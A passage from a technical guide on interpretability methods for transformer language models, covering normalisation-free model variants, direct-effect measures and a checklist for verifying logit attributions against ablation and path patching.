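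The models without normalisation are somewhat worse and clearly overconfident, partly because their entropy neurons no longer work. On filtered text, their loss is 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. Outside the filtered set, the GPT-2 XL version has such high loss on a few sequences that its average loss there rises to 130. These models also differ from the originals, so a result found in one still needs checking in the other.

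Removing normalisation does not stop later components from erasing an earlier one's output or making up for its absence. The study also found that it did not improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching. Other nonlinear parts of the model are probably the main source of error in those estimates.

For most purposes, it is simpler to keep the original model and compute the measured direct effect for the leading components. This takes one subtraction and one normalisation per component, without rerunning the model. However, these figures no longer add up to the logit difference, so they work better as a check on the split than as a replacement for it.

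### Checks before relying on a split

1. Add up all the contributions, including those of the embedding and the biases, and compare the sum with the model's own logit difference. A match doesn't rule out erasure, self-repair or a changing scale, because the sum is correct in all three cases.
2. For the leading components, compute the measured direct effect as well. If it differs much from the direct contribution, report both.
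3. Look for components whose contributions are large, opposite and correlated across prompts. Subtract the earlier one's output from the later one's input. If the later contribution shrinks, treat the two as a unit and report their sum.
4. Repeat the split on prompts with different right answers. A component that favors the same token every time isn't using the prompt to choose it.
5. Ablate the leading components, first one at a time and then together, using their outputs on other prompts instead of zeros. Then recompute the whole split on the damaged model.
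6. Use path patching with all other heads held at their original outputs. If this has a large effect and a full ablation has a small one, other heads have probably made up the difference.

Comparing the direct contribution with the result of the ablation narrows down the explanation:

| Direct contribution | Effect of ablation | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large | About the same | The component acts mostly on the logits directly |
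| Large | Small | Erasure, self-repair or a smaller scale |
| Small | Large | The component acts through later ones |
| Small | Small | The component is irrelevant here, or is a backup |

In the second row, the recomputed split from step 5 helps distinguish the causes. If a later component's negative contribution has shrunk, the cause is probably erasure. If a component's contribution has grown from almost nothing, that component is probably a backup. If all the remaining contributions have grown by the same factor, the scale has changed.
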